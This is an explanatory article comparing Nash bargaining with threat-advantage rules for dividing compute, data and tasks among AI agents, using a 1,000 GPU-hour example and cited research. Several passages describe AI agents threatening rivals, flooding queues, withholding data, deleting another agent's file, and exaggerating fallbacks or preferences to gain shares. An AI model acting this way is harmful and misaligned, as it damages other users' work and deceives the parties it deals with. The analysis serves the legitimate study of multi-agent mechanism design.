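# Nash bargaining and threat-based division of shared resources among AI agents

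## What must be settled when AI agents want the same resource?

Bargaining theory, a part of economics and game theory, studies how parties divide something when all of them can do better with an agreement than without one. AI agents, meaning programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, now face the same problem. Companies and individual users run many of them side by side, often with different goals, and the agents may want the same processors, data or jobs. A contested resource is one that more than one agent wants and that no settled right assigns.

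Two families of rules could decide how the agents divide the resource. Nash bargaining, introduced by the mathematician John Nash, splits what the agents gain from an agreement compared with what they would get without one. Threat-advantage rules give larger shares to agents that are better able to hurt or defeat the others.

AI agents already compete for resources in working systems. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes hundreds of agents at the company Cursor that competed to claim tasks while working towards a common goal on a single software project. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment in which each coding agent instead has its own tasks, deadline and budget, and must negotiate with the others for time on one shared machine. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni) considers future advanced AIs that bargain over legal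 settlements or over how to divide compute among the people and organisations with a stake in it.

### Utility, fallback and surplus

A bargaining problem consists of the outcomes the agents could agree on and the outcome if they do not agree. Comparing these outcomes requires a number, called utility, for how much each agent likes each one.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives utility from choices between gambles. If an agent finds a guaranteed 500 GPU-hours exactly as good as a coin toss between 1,000 hours and none, then 500 hours have half the utility of 1,000, on a scale where no hours count as zero. (A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI work.) An agent whose job needs 800 hours and is worthless if left half done would prefer the coin toss, because its utility barely rises until the 800th hour and then jumps.

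The scale of an agent's utilities is arbitrary, because multiplying them all by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the preferences they describe. So we can't conclude that an agent with a utility of 10 for a resource wants it more than another agent with a utility of 5.

Each possible agreement gives every agent some utility, and the set of all these payoffs is called the feasible set. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) states the classical two-party problem as a feasible set plus one point, the "status quo". *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) uses the now more common name for that point, the disagreement point, and writes it as d = (d₁, d₂), the payoffs to agents 1 and 2 if they reach no agreement. A plainer word for it is "fallback". An agent that understands its situation will not accept less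 than its fallback, since it can get that much by walking away.

The surplus is the total payoff from agreement minus the sum of the disagreement payoffs. If two agents would get 2 and 3 without a deal, and 9 in total with one, the surplus is 4.

That sum adds one agent's utility to another's, which is not always justified. It makes sense when utility is transferable, meaning that the agents can pay one another in a unit that all of them value equally at the margin. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes this as the case in which players may make monetary side payments. This makes the problem much simpler, because the agents can pick whichever plan has the largest total and then use payments to settle how much each one gets.

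It is less clear that agents will usually have such a unit. Kumar and colleagues give their agents credits to bid with, but an agent an hour from its deadline may be far more willing to give up a credit than one with a full day left.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other feasible outcome makes some agent better off without making another worse off. Suppose two agents are dividing 1,000 GPU-hours and each wants as many as possible. Giving each agent 450 hours and leaving 100 idle is inefficient. Splits of 500 and 500, 900 and 100, and 1,000 and 0 are all efficient. Efficiency rules out waste but leaves the division almost entirely open, so the agents need another rule to choose a split.

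### Compute, data and tasks

Compute, the processing time and memory that AI work runs on, is usually divisible, but two agents cannot use the same part at once. In a scenario from *You Only Align Once* (2026), two teams divide it by capacity. They share a cluster with 80 GB of GPU memory, and each gets 40 GB if both request the standard quota. Either team can instead request 60 GB or more, but contention for memory can crash the servers. In Kumar and colleagues' environment, the agents divide time. They negotiate over the order and length of slots on a single machine, and an agent without a slot cannot compile code or run tests.

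Agents can share a machine without a dispute. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for conflict over resources with a limited capacity. Let C_R be the total capacity, C_A the amount that a running task occupies and C_B the amount that a new task requires. The tasks conflict when C_A + C_B > C_R, or when sharing the resource slows the new task below the speed it needs. The running task's use of the resource must also cause the problem, which means that the new task works when the resource is free, fails while the running task holds it, and works again after the running task releases it.

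Some computer resources, such as a network port or a file lock, can have only one holder at a time. Any two simultaneous claims on such a resource conflict, and it cannot be divided into shares.

One agent might warn another that, unless it gets a larger share of compute, it will fill the queue with long jobs and make the other miss its deadline. Agents can also harm a rival without any warning. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents compete for limited GPU time and can pay for priority. One of them reasoned that it and a second agent could use up the eight remaining standard-price hours, leaving none for the third. This would have left the third agent worse off, but it is hard to call the plan pure aggression because it also served the other two agents' own schedules.

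Data is different because it is nonrival, meaning that many agents can use it at once. *Consumers should own their data* (Jones and Tonetti) points out that a thousand firms can train their algorithms on the same data as easily as one firm can. Agents don't have to divide the data, so they must instead settle who may use it and whether anyone may keep it exclusive. Exclusivity can be valuable even though sharing leaves the holder's own copy intact. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) argues that firms may hoard data for fear that a competitor will displace them, and that society then gets too little use out of it.

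Suppose two agents are bargaining over access to a dataset that is worth 10 to an agent that holds it alone, and 7 to each agent if both have it. Without a deal, the holder gets 10 and the other agent gets 0. Sharing raises the total to 14, a surplus of 4. The holder loses 3 by sharing and the other agent gains 7, so any payment to the holder between 3 and 7 leaves both at least as well off as before. Without some means of payment, the holder would refuse to share. The obvious threat is to withhold data that the other agent needs, such as records it must have to check its own results.

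Tasks are often indivisible, and several agents may want the same task or all may want to avoid it. Lin saw both problems at Cursor, where agents at first had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, with a lock to prevent two agents from taking the same one. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. A looser arrangement without locks was more robust, but agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. The bad fallback when agents can't agree on who takes an unwanted task is that nobody does it.

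Cursor ended the competition for tasks by having planner agents create them and worker agents complete the ones they receive. According to Lin, this solved most of the coordination problems. It works when one owner commands all the agents. Agents with different owners have no common planner, so they need another way to handle a task that only one of them can have. They can take turns, one can pay the other, or they can draw lots. Nash explicitly allowed for a fair bargain in which the parties agree to let chance decide who benefits. A typical threat over tasks would be to leave unfinished a job that the other agent's work depends on.

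### The running example: 1,000 GPU-hours a day

A simple case will make the rules easier to compare. Two agents, A and B, compete for 1,000 GPU-hours a day on a cluster to which neither has a settled right. Both value the hours linearly, at one unit of utility per hour. They can also transfer hours to each other, which makes utility transferable.

If A and B agree, they can split the 1,000 hours in any way they like. If they fail to agree and fight over the cluster, they are in open conflict, which destroys a fraction of the hours called the destruction share, written δ. Here δ = 0.4, so the fight destroys 400 hours, the winner gets the remaining 600, and the loser gets nothing.

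These figures are illustrative and do not describe a real cluster, but conflict can realistically destroy part of what the agents want. One way is by crashing servers. Xie and colleagues describe another, in which an agent runs out of disk space and clears a folder to make room. This deletes a large file that a second agent has just finished downloading, so the second agent has to start again.

Only 600 hours survive a conflict, whichever agent wins. If open conflict is the fallback, the surplus from agreement is 400 hours. The set-up does not yet include each agent's chance of winning, or how much an agent must give up to improve that chance, and the rules differ a great deal in how they treat both. Linear value is probably the least realistic assumption, since real jobs have deadlines and minimum sizes, but it keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

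### Two meanings of escalation

"Escalation" can mean either that agents arm more heavily or threaten greater harm, or that they move from threats to open conflict. Arming here means spending any resources to improve one's position in a possible conflict. Baumann describes both kinds of escalation among nations. Nations that would prefer to coexist peacefully may worry about the threat from a neighbour, and this leads to arms races and preemptive wars.

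Either can happen without the other. Suppose A and B each spend 100 hours every day preparing for a fight and then divide the remaining 800 peacefully. They have escalated in the first sense and lost 200 hours, although no fight took place. Two agents that have hardly armed can also end up in open conflict. In DiGiovanni's model, this can happen when they lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% of the resource for one and 70% for the other. Each agent then turns to its outside option, which may be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict.

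A rule could plausibly reduce one kind of escalation and increase the other, so it matters which kind a claim about "less conflict" refers to. Published definitions do not always distinguish the two. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict as any outcome that falls short of Pareto efficiency among agents whose interests partly overlap, which includes both the peaceful waste of 200 hours and the fight. "Open conflict" is narrower and means only a failure to agree, after which agents carry out their threats or fight over the resource.

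### How far can threats move the fallback?

Coercion can affect the division under Nash bargaining as well as under threat advantage, because Nash bargaining also depends on the disagreement point. An agent that can worsen the other's fallback without much worsening its own may get a larger share, even if both follow Nash's rule exactly.

Nash avoided this problem in 1950 by considering only the simpler case in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Refusing to trade fits that assumption, but flooding the other agent's queue with jobs does not. Whether withholding data fits depends on whether the other agent already relies on it. An agent that never had the data is no worse off after a refusal, but one that has built its work on access loses something when the access stops.

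Some systems have a fixed fallback, meaning a disagreement point that no agent can change by arming or threatening. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), two language-model agents, one for automated vehicles and one for human-driven vehicles, bargain over shares of a road. They have a deal once their public claims add up to no more than the whole road. If they run out of rounds, each side gets a share in proportion to its traffic density. This fallback is fixed with respect to the bidding because it doesn't depend on what either side last demanded.

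Much of the economics of conflict starts from the opposite case. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies agents that make costly and irreversible investments in "guns". These investments may raise an agent's own payoff from a fight, but they also shrink what is left to divide. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) counts spending on litigation among such efforts, so the reasoning also applies where there are no literal weapons. Both the disagreement point and the set of efficient agreements depend on these efforts.

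The designer of a system therefore has to choose the disagreement point before any bargaining starts, and that choice can decide the result. *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (2025) shows this for agents that negotiate over network resources. The choice there is "not innocuous" because, if the designer picks the fallback that the network would actually enforce, one agent already has the best outcome it can get, and no agreement offers it any surplus.

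Rules also differ in how strongly they respond to a given change in the fallback. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* compares several rules and finds that their sensitivity to what each side would get from war affects how much the sides arm, and so how much of the resource remains for production and trade. Two designers could thus both choose Nash bargaining for the 1,000 GPU-hours and create very different incentives, if one fixes the fallback in advance and the other lets it track what each agent would expect from a fight. The second design has much in common with a threat-advantage rule. Designers therefore need to establish how far any rule lets threats change the fallback.

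## How does Nash bargaining divide a resource?

Nash's 1950 rule takes the feasible set and the disagreement point as given and picks one agreement. With two agents, this is the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the agents' utilities under the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs. Each bracket is what one agent gains from the deal. The product is zero if either agent gains nothing, so the rule never leaves an agent at its fallback when both could do better.

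Nash began with conditions, or axioms, that an agreement between two rational and equally skilled bargainers should meet. He then proved that only the product formula meets them all.

### The four axioms

- Efficiency: no other feasible agreement is better for both agents.
- Symmetry: if the two agents are in interchangeable positions, they get equal utility.
- Independence of the utility scale: the arbitrary choice of zero and unit for an agent's utilities does not affect the agreement.
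- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the agents would choose an agreement from a large set of options, they still choose it when some of the other options disappear.

Because Nash bargaining is scale independent, it cannot compare how much different agents need a resource, which may seem odd. Suppose two agents want the same indivisible task, cannot pay one another, and get nothing without a deal. If agent 1 gets the task with probability p, the product of their gains is p(1 − p) multiplied by the two agents' values for the task. This is largest at p = ½, whatever those values are. The solution is therefore a coin toss, even if one agent's owner needs the task far more.

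### Why the axioms lead to a product

The proof requires a convex feasible set, which means that any point on a straight line between two feasible payoff pairs is also feasible. Lotteries guarantee this, since the agents can let chance choose between two deals.

One feasible point has the largest product of gains. Scale independence allows us to set both fallbacks to zero and choose units in which this point is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If (3, 0.5) were feasible, for example, a lottery with a 10% chance of (3, 0.5) and a 90% chance of (1, 1) would give (1.2, 0.95). The product of those utilities is 1.14, which contradicts the assumption that the largest product is 1.

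The whole feasible set therefore lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Nash draws a square around it, with one side on that line and symmetric between the two agents. If the square were the feasible set, efficiency and symmetry would leave (1, 1) as the only possible agreement. The real feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by the independence of irrelevant alternatives the agents choose (1, 1) there too.

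In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap possessions without using money. Under Nash's solution, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. As part of the trade, Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56. Maximizing the sum of the gains would leave the ball with Bill, but maximizing the product moves it to Jack, because the transfer raises Jack's gain by a quarter and lowers Bill's by only a seventh.

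Adding utilities also requires a common scale, and a poor choice of scale can leave one party worse off than it would be without a deal. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example with two players who would each get 0 without a compromise. If each player's utilities are scaled by how much they vary across outcomes and the sum is then maximised, one player gets 3 and the other gets −1, so the second player has no reason to take part.

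### Dividing the 1,000 GPU-hours

When utility is transferable and the agents have a total of M to divide, agent 2 gets M − u₁ and the product becomes (u₁ − d₁)(M − u₁ − d₂). The two brackets always add up to the surplus, M − d₁ − d₂. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each agent gets its fallback plus half the surplus:

u₁ = d₁ + (M − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (M + d₁ − d₂)/2

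Suppose that without a deal over agents A and B's 1,000 GPU-hours, the cluster's operator gives A 300 hours and B 100, and leaves the rest idle. The surplus is 600 hours, and each agent gets half of it, so A ends up with 300 + 300 = 600 hours and B with 100 + 300 = 400. The product of their gains is 300 × 300 = 90,000. Splitting the 1,000 hours equally would give gains of 200 and 400, with a product of only 80,000.

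The formula depends on the difference between the fallbacks. Raising A's fallback by 100 hours gives A 50 more hours, and so does lowering B's by 100. If both fallbacks fall by the same amount, the division doesn't change. Variable-threat bargaining, Nash's 1953 extension, builds on this property.

The result changes when an agent has diminishing returns. Suppose both fallbacks are zero, B still values hours linearly, and A values x hours at √x. A would be indifferent between 250 hours for certain and a coin toss between 1,000 hours and none. The rule maximises √x(1,000 − x), which gives A about 333 hours and B about 667.

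At an equal split, one more hour would raise A's utility by about 0.1%, but losing that hour would lower B's by 0.2%. Moving hours from A to B therefore increases the product until the two percentages are equal. In Nash's theory, the curve of A's utility describes its attitude to risk, and a cautious bargainer settles for less. Someone who thinks of fairness as helping whoever has least might instead expect A to get more hours, since A gets a lot of value from its first few.

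Lotteries change the division in the earlier example of a job that needs 800 hours. Suppose A has that job, B values hours linearly, and both fallbacks are zero. Without lotteries, the only agreement that helps both agents gives A 800 hours and B 200. With lotteries, the rule chooses this split with 62.5% probability and otherwise gives B the whole cluster. B then gets 500 hours on average.

### Alternating offers

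The axioms describe an agreement but not how self-interested agents would reach it. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out a procedure that Rubinstein analysed in 1982. One agent proposes a division, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. They can continue indefinitely, but delay reduces what an agreement is worth to them.

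In one version of the model, each rejection carries a small risk, q, that the talks break down and leave the agents with their fallbacks. Let s be the surplus and x the part that the proposer keeps. An agent that rejects an offer has a 1 − q chance of becoming the next proposer and keeping x, so it will accept any offer of at least (1 − q)x. The proposer offers exactly that, so s − x = (1 − q)x and x = s/(2 − q).

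With the surplus of 600 hours and a 10% risk of breakdown, A gets about 616 hours if it proposes first. At a 1% risk it gets about 602, and as the risk approaches zero its share approaches the 600 hours Nash's rule gives it. Neither agent gains by announcing that an offer is final, because the other knows the agent making the threat would rather keep bargaining than carry it out.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analysed this version and another in which the agents are impatient. In both, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, "with the proper disagreement point chosen".

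That condition is important because an option to leave affects the split differently from a breakdown payoff. In a variant that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe, an agent can leave for an outside option after refusing an offer. The option has no effect unless it is better than what the agent would get by continuing to bargain. Suppose A could leave for 300 hours and B for 100, both get nothing while they talk, and they are equally patient. They would split the cluster almost exactly 500 to 500. If A could leave for 700 hours, it would get about 700. So the same fallbacks of 300 and 100 hours give A 600 hours if the agents receive them after a chance breakdown, but only about 500 if the agents have to choose to leave.

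The result is sensitive to other details too:

- If delay erodes A's payoff at twice the rate of B's, A gets only about a third of the surplus. An agent close to its deadline could be in this position.
- If each round of delay instead costs each agent a fixed amount, the agent with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of the surplus, even if the difference is tiny.
- If the agents can divide the resource only into a hundred equal blocks and lose less than 1% of its value per round, any division can be an equilibrium.

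Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, derives an equal split differently. Two players each choose how tough to be, and being tougher brings a player a larger share but raises the risk that both get nothing. A player with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which leads the two to equal shares. In his first example, however, the talks fail half the time, so an equal split when the players agree does not mean that they usually agree. He can make breakdowns rare by assuming that the risk rises more steeply with toughness.

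### More than two agents

With n agents, the rule maximizes the product of their gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)…(uₙ − dₙ). When utility is transferable, each agent gets its fallback plus 1/n of the surplus. If an agent C with no fallback joins A and B, the surplus is still 600 hours, so each agent gains 200 and A gets 500, B gets 300 and C gets 200.

The Nash solution has weaker support from strategic models when many agents bargain. According to Rasmusen, no model of bargaining among many self-interested players has become standard. The solution also ignores deals within subgroups, because the disagreement point covers only the case in which nobody reaches a deal. Suppose three agents would get 333 hours each under the Nash solution and nothing if nobody reached a deal, but two of them could run 900 hours' worth of jobs without the third. Those two would do better on their own. Treutlein shows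 that the Nash solution can be unstable in this way.

The number of agents can also change the result when some of them share a goal. In Treutlein's example, two of three players have the same utility function, and the Nash solution gives that function two thirds of the gains. He considers this a strength, because each player's preferences count. It looks more like a weakness if an owner can create agents at will. With zero fallbacks, an owner with one agent facing one rival gets 500 of the 1,000 hours. If the owner adds a second agent with the same goal, the rule maximises u × u × (1,000 − u), where u is the owner's hours, and the owner gets 667. A designer applying the rule to AI agents would probably need to count owners instead of agents.

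### Proportional fairness

When every fallback is zero, Nash's rule gives the same result as proportional fairness, a standard criterion for sharing network capacity. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that two classes of rate-control algorithm are stable around an optimum that meets this criterion. Engineers also use proportional fairness to time traffic signals, according to *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020).

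*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) gives the formal definition. An allocation x* is proportionally fair if, for every other feasible allocation x,

Σᵢ [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(x*)] / uᵢ(x*) ≤ 0

No change to the allocation produces percentage gains in utility that add up to more than the percentage losses. The allocation also maximises the sum of the logarithms of the agents' utilities, which is the same as maximising the product of the utilities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

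The earlier division of 333 hours for A and 667 for B meets this test. Moving to an equal split would raise A's utility by 22.5% and lower B's by 25%.

Suppose two agents take turns on a machine, and A completes 100 units of work an hour while B completes 10. Proportional fairness gives each of them half the time, so in an average hour A completes 50 units and B completes 5. Giving A all the time would raise the total from 55 to 100, and making their output equal would cut it to about 18. *Controlled Matching Game for Resource Allocation and User Association in WLANs* (Touati, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2015) describes the same pattern in Wi-Fi networks, where equal airtime leads to proportionally fair data rates.

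*Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) shows that a proportionally fair division among k agents gives up at most (k − 1)/k of the highest possible total utility, which is half for two agents. The loss here is 45%. The paper also notes that some problems have no proportionally fair division. A's 800-hour job is one of them if the agents cannot use lotteries. Taking the 800 hours from A lowers its utility by 100% but raises B's by 400%.

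The two rules differ once agents have a fallback if bargaining fails. If the operator guaranteed A 600 hours and B 100, proportional fairness would still split the cluster equally, and A would refuse. Nash's rule would give A 750 and B 250.

### Objections to the rule

Economists have disputed the independence of irrelevant alternatives more than the other axioms. Suppose both fallbacks are zero and both agents value hours linearly, so each gets 500 hours. A software limit then prevents B from using more than 500. The 500–500 split is still available, so the axiom requires the agents to keep it. B now gets all it can use, while A gets half of what it can use. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces this axiom and divides gains in proportion to each agent's best possible gain. It would give A 667 hours.

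Nash defended the axiom by imagining that the agents settle on a fair deal and then agree to rule out some of the options they did not choose. They would have no reason to change the deal. This argument is persuasive if the excluded options were never relevant, but A's and B's best possible outcomes are arguably part of what makes a deal fair.

With many agents, Treutlein prefers to replace the axiom with a condition from Lensberg (1988). It requires that if a group renegotiates while everyone else's payoffs stay fixed, the group reaches the same result. In the three-agent example, if C keeps its 200 hours, A and B have 800 left to divide, and Nash's rule again gives them 500 and 300. Together with the other three axioms, this condition also implies Nash's product rule.

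Misreporting is a more practical problem. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, but AI agents may have to rely on each other's reports. If A values hours at √x, it gets 333 hours by reporting this truthfully and 500 by claiming to value them linearly. A can also exaggerate its fallback. In the example with fallbacks of 300 and 100, claiming a fallback of 400 raises A's share from 600 to 650.

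If both agents exaggerate their fallbacks, they can fail to reach a deal. Suppose A claims a fallback of 600 hours and B claims 500. Their claims add up to more than the cluster has, so there seems to be no surplus and they do not agree, although the true surplus is 600 hours.

The axioms also don't determine the disagreement point. *Distributed Algorithms for Complete and Partial Information Games on Interference Channels* (2016), which applies Nash bargaining to wireless transmitters, calls the choice a major issue. Researchers often use an equilibrium, which is what the parties would get if each acted in its own interest without a deal, but the paper's own calculations use zero. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* argues that an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair outcome even when the bargaining is rational. The product formula is therefore a good reason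 to call a division fair only if there is a separate reason to accept the disagreement point.

### Building the solution into negotiating agents

An agent that learns to negotiate by copying people may not reach the Nash solution. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) trained several models on records of human negotiations and compared the results with the Nash solution. They measured Nash efficiency, which is the average product of gains that a model achieves divided by the highest possible average. On CaSiNo, a collection of negotiations over food, water and firewood for a camping trip, a model trained to predict human outcomes scored 0.03%. The researchers explain that people often accept early and inefficient deals, and the models reproduce them.

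The paper's own system is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a proposed pair of utilities. It receives each side's disagreement point, budget and priority weight. In the last steps, a correction pushes the proposal towards a larger product of the two sides' gains and away from any outcome that leaves either side below its disagreement point.

| Data | Nash efficiency without the correction | With the correction |
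|---|---|---|
| 25,000 artificial two-party problems | 24.29% | 99.45% |
| CaSiNo | 5.64% | 54.24% |
| Deal or No Deal (dividing books, hats and balls) | 67.47% | 88.67% |

With the correction, every proposal gave both sides at least their fallback. The timing of the correction also affected the results. Applying it at every step cut efficiency on the artificial problems to 59.29%, and adjusting only the finished proposal raised the CaSiNo score to only 5.90%.

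These scores are probably optimistic, because Singh and colleagues chose the settings for each dataset based on how well those settings performed on the test data. The system also assumes the same feasible set everywhere, a quarter-circle with a radius of 1. If the fallbacks are known, an ordinary optimiser could find the best point in that region directly. The method outputs a pair of utilities but doesn't ensure that any actual division of the food, water and firewood would produce them.

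The researchers tested only two-party negotiations and assumed that the system knows both sides' true fallbacks and priorities. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in adversarial settings, where an agent could steer the proposal in its favour by exaggerating its fallback.

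## How does division by threat advantage work?

Threat-advantage rules give a larger share to an agent that is better able to hurt or defeat the others than they are to hurt or defeat it. An early example comes from moral philosophy.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

In 1954 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite gave a lecture at Cambridge called *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), he was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. In the published version (Braithwaite 1955), a classical pianist and a jazz trumpeter live next door to each other. Each disturbs the other by playing, and they want a fair way to decide who plays when.

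On any evening both can play, neither can play, or one can play alone. Braithwaite measured how much each man likes these four outcomes through choices between gambles, as Nash had done. For the division itself he drew mainly on a scheme that Howard Raiffa had published in 1953. Suppes's review (1958) of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* explains how it works:

1. Put the two men's utilities on a common scale.
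2. For each combination of actions, subtract one man's utility from the other's. The result is his relative advantage.
3. Treat the relative advantage as the score in a zero-sum game, where one man tries to raise it and the other tries to lower it. Such a game has a value, which is the score that each man can secure whatever the other does.
4. Of all the outcomes with that relative advantage, choose the one that is best for both.

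Here is the scheme with invented numbers.

| Who plays | Pianist's utility | Trumpeter's utility | Trumpeter's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Trumpeter only | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Pianist only | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Neither | 3 | 1 | −2 |

The trumpeter increases his advantage by playing, and the pianist reduces it by playing, whatever the other does. Both therefore play in the zero-sum game, and the trumpeter's advantage is 4.

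Playing at the same time is bad for both of them, so the last step is to find an arrangement that is better for both and keeps the same gap of 4 between their utilities. If the trumpeter plays alone on three evenings out of four and the pianist plays alone on the fourth, their average utilities are 8 and 4, each 3 units higher than if they both played every night.

The trumpeter gets more evenings because he minds the noise less. If he disliked it as much as the pianist does, and had a utility of 1 when both play, the scheme would give them equal time.

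The result also depends on the common scale. Doubling all the trumpeter's utilities leaves his preferences unchanged, but it cuts his share under the scheme from six evenings in eight to five. Nash's 1950 rule does not depend on the scale. With both men playing as the fallback, it gives the trumpeter six evenings in eight either way.

Braithwaite proposed a natural common unit. He distinguished a prudential strategy, which gives a man his best guaranteed payoff, from a counter-prudential strategy, which limits what the other man can get. He assumed that each man would gain the same amount by switching from the first to the second while his neighbour stays prudential. Suppes admired the attempt but doubted the assumption, because Braithwaite defended it almost entirely with the geometry of a parabola. The neighbours would probably not accept an arbitrator's advice on those grounds.

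Agents A and B in the running example don't need a special unit, since both value GPU-hours equally and can transfer them.

### Is threat advantage a fair basis for division?

The political philosopher John Rawls denied in *A Theory of Justice* that giving to each according to threat advantage is a conception of justice at all. He repeated the point in *Justice as Fairness*, writing that threat advantage "is not the basis of political justice" (quoted in Otsuka, 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). His reason is that a fair agreement between free and equal persons has to remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time, including those from wealth, political power and native endowments.

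Rawls was writing about principles for a society's basic institutions, so his claim doesn't directly condemn a hard bargain over one evening's music or one day's compute. But the example of the musicians clarifies his objection. The trumpeter gets extra evenings because he can tolerate a noise that the pianist can't stand, and it's hard to see why this should entitle him to more time.

Rawls preferred to measure each party's gains using an equal division as the baseline, which in bargaining terms replaces the disagreement point with a fairer one. This matters most when cooperation increases the total to be shared. A fixed supply of 1,000 GPU-hours doesn't grow if A and B cooperate, so starting from an equal division would give each agent 500.

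Social-contract theorists in the tradition from Thomas Hobbes to David Gauthier reply that if morality is a way of settling conflicts to everyone's advantage, each party must do better under the settlement than without it. A powerful party can do well without a settlement, so it would have no reason to accept one that ignored its power and left it worse off. An agreement that benefits everyone therefore has to reflect bargaining power to some extent.

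This reply is correct, but mutual advantage only requires that each agent get at least what it could expect from a fight. It doesn't require shares to be proportional to power. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning a fight over the cluster, and the fight would leave 600 hours. A can then expect 480 hours from fighting and B can expect 120. Any division that gives A between 480 and 880 hours is better for both agents than fighting, including an equal split. If A's chance were 90%, it could expect 540 hours from a fight, and an equal split would no longer be enough.

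Under this reply, an agent also counts as better off whenever it avoids a harm the other agent would otherwise cause. The pianist gains from the arrangement compared with noise every night, but he loses a great deal compared with having no neighbour, since he could then play undisturbed every evening. Whether the deal is to his advantage depends on which of these we use as the starting point, and Rawls disputed that choice.

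### Nash's variable-threat game

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory of bargaining to cases where threats matter. He had already described two ways to reach a solution in a RAND Corporation paper of the same title (Nash, 1950). One uses axioms, and the other models the negotiation itself as a game.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) explain in *Cooperative strategic games* that variable-threat bargaining has two stages. First, each agent declares what it will do if the talks fail. The payoffs from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point. Second, the agents choose the joint plan with the best result and use Nash's 1950 rule to divide the gain over the disagreement point.

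With transferable utility, that rule gives agent 1 (M + d₁ − d₂)/2 and agent 2 the rest, where M is the largest total the agents can achieve together. The threats do not affect M, because the agents reach a deal and never carry them out. Each agent therefore maximises its payoff by choosing the threat that maximises its own fallback minus the other's. This is the same zero-sum game as in Raiffa's scheme.

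Suppose a threat would cost the agent making it c and would cost its target h. The difference between their fallbacks changes by h − c in favour of the agent making the threat, so that agent's share changes by

(h − c)/2

A threat is worth making only if it would hurt the target more than the agent making it.

In the earlier example, the cluster's operator gives A 300 hours and B 100 if they don't agree, and Nash's rule gives A 600 hours and B 400. Suppose A can threaten to flood the queue with useless jobs, which would reduce A's fallback by 50 hours and B's by 80. A's share rises to 615 hours. If flooding the queue reduced A's fallback by 110 hours instead, the threat would lower A's share to 585, and A would do better not to make it.

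B can make a threat too. Suppose B can block a file that A's jobs need, which would lose B 20 hours and A 120. This threat moves 50 hours from A's share to B's. If both agents make their threats, and carrying out A's threat would lose A 50 hours, the fallbacks are 130 hours for A and 0 for B. A then gets 565 hours and B gets 435.

The agents still use all 1,000 hours, but if they failed to agree, they would now have only 130 hours between them, compared with 400 before they made any threats. In this sense the threats have escalated, even though neither agent has done any harm.

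### Threats must be binding

An agent that would regret carrying out its threat has to convince the other agent that it would carry it out anyway. The variable-threat model assumes that each agent can commit to its threat in advance. Harsanyi and Selten made this assumption part of their definition of variable threats in 1972, in a passage that Kalai and Kalai (2011) quote in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*. The assumption is strong, and the alternating-offers model does not make it.

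An example from Kohlberg and Neyman shows how much the division depends on commitment. Two players can get a total of 6. If each acts in its own interest, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 5. Player 1 can also take an action that leaves both with nothing. Standard equilibrium analysis leaves this option out because player 1 would lose 1 by using it. In variable-threat bargaining, player 1 can commit to the threat. Player 2 would lose 5 if it were carried out and player 1 only 1, so they end up with 3 each.

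Kohlberg and Neyman argue that negotiating players cannot ignore such a threat. That seems right if player 1 can commit in advance to carrying it out. An AI agent might do this by running code that the other agent can inspect and that nobody can change during the talks. An agent that can reconsider after the talks fail would have more trouble making the threat believable.

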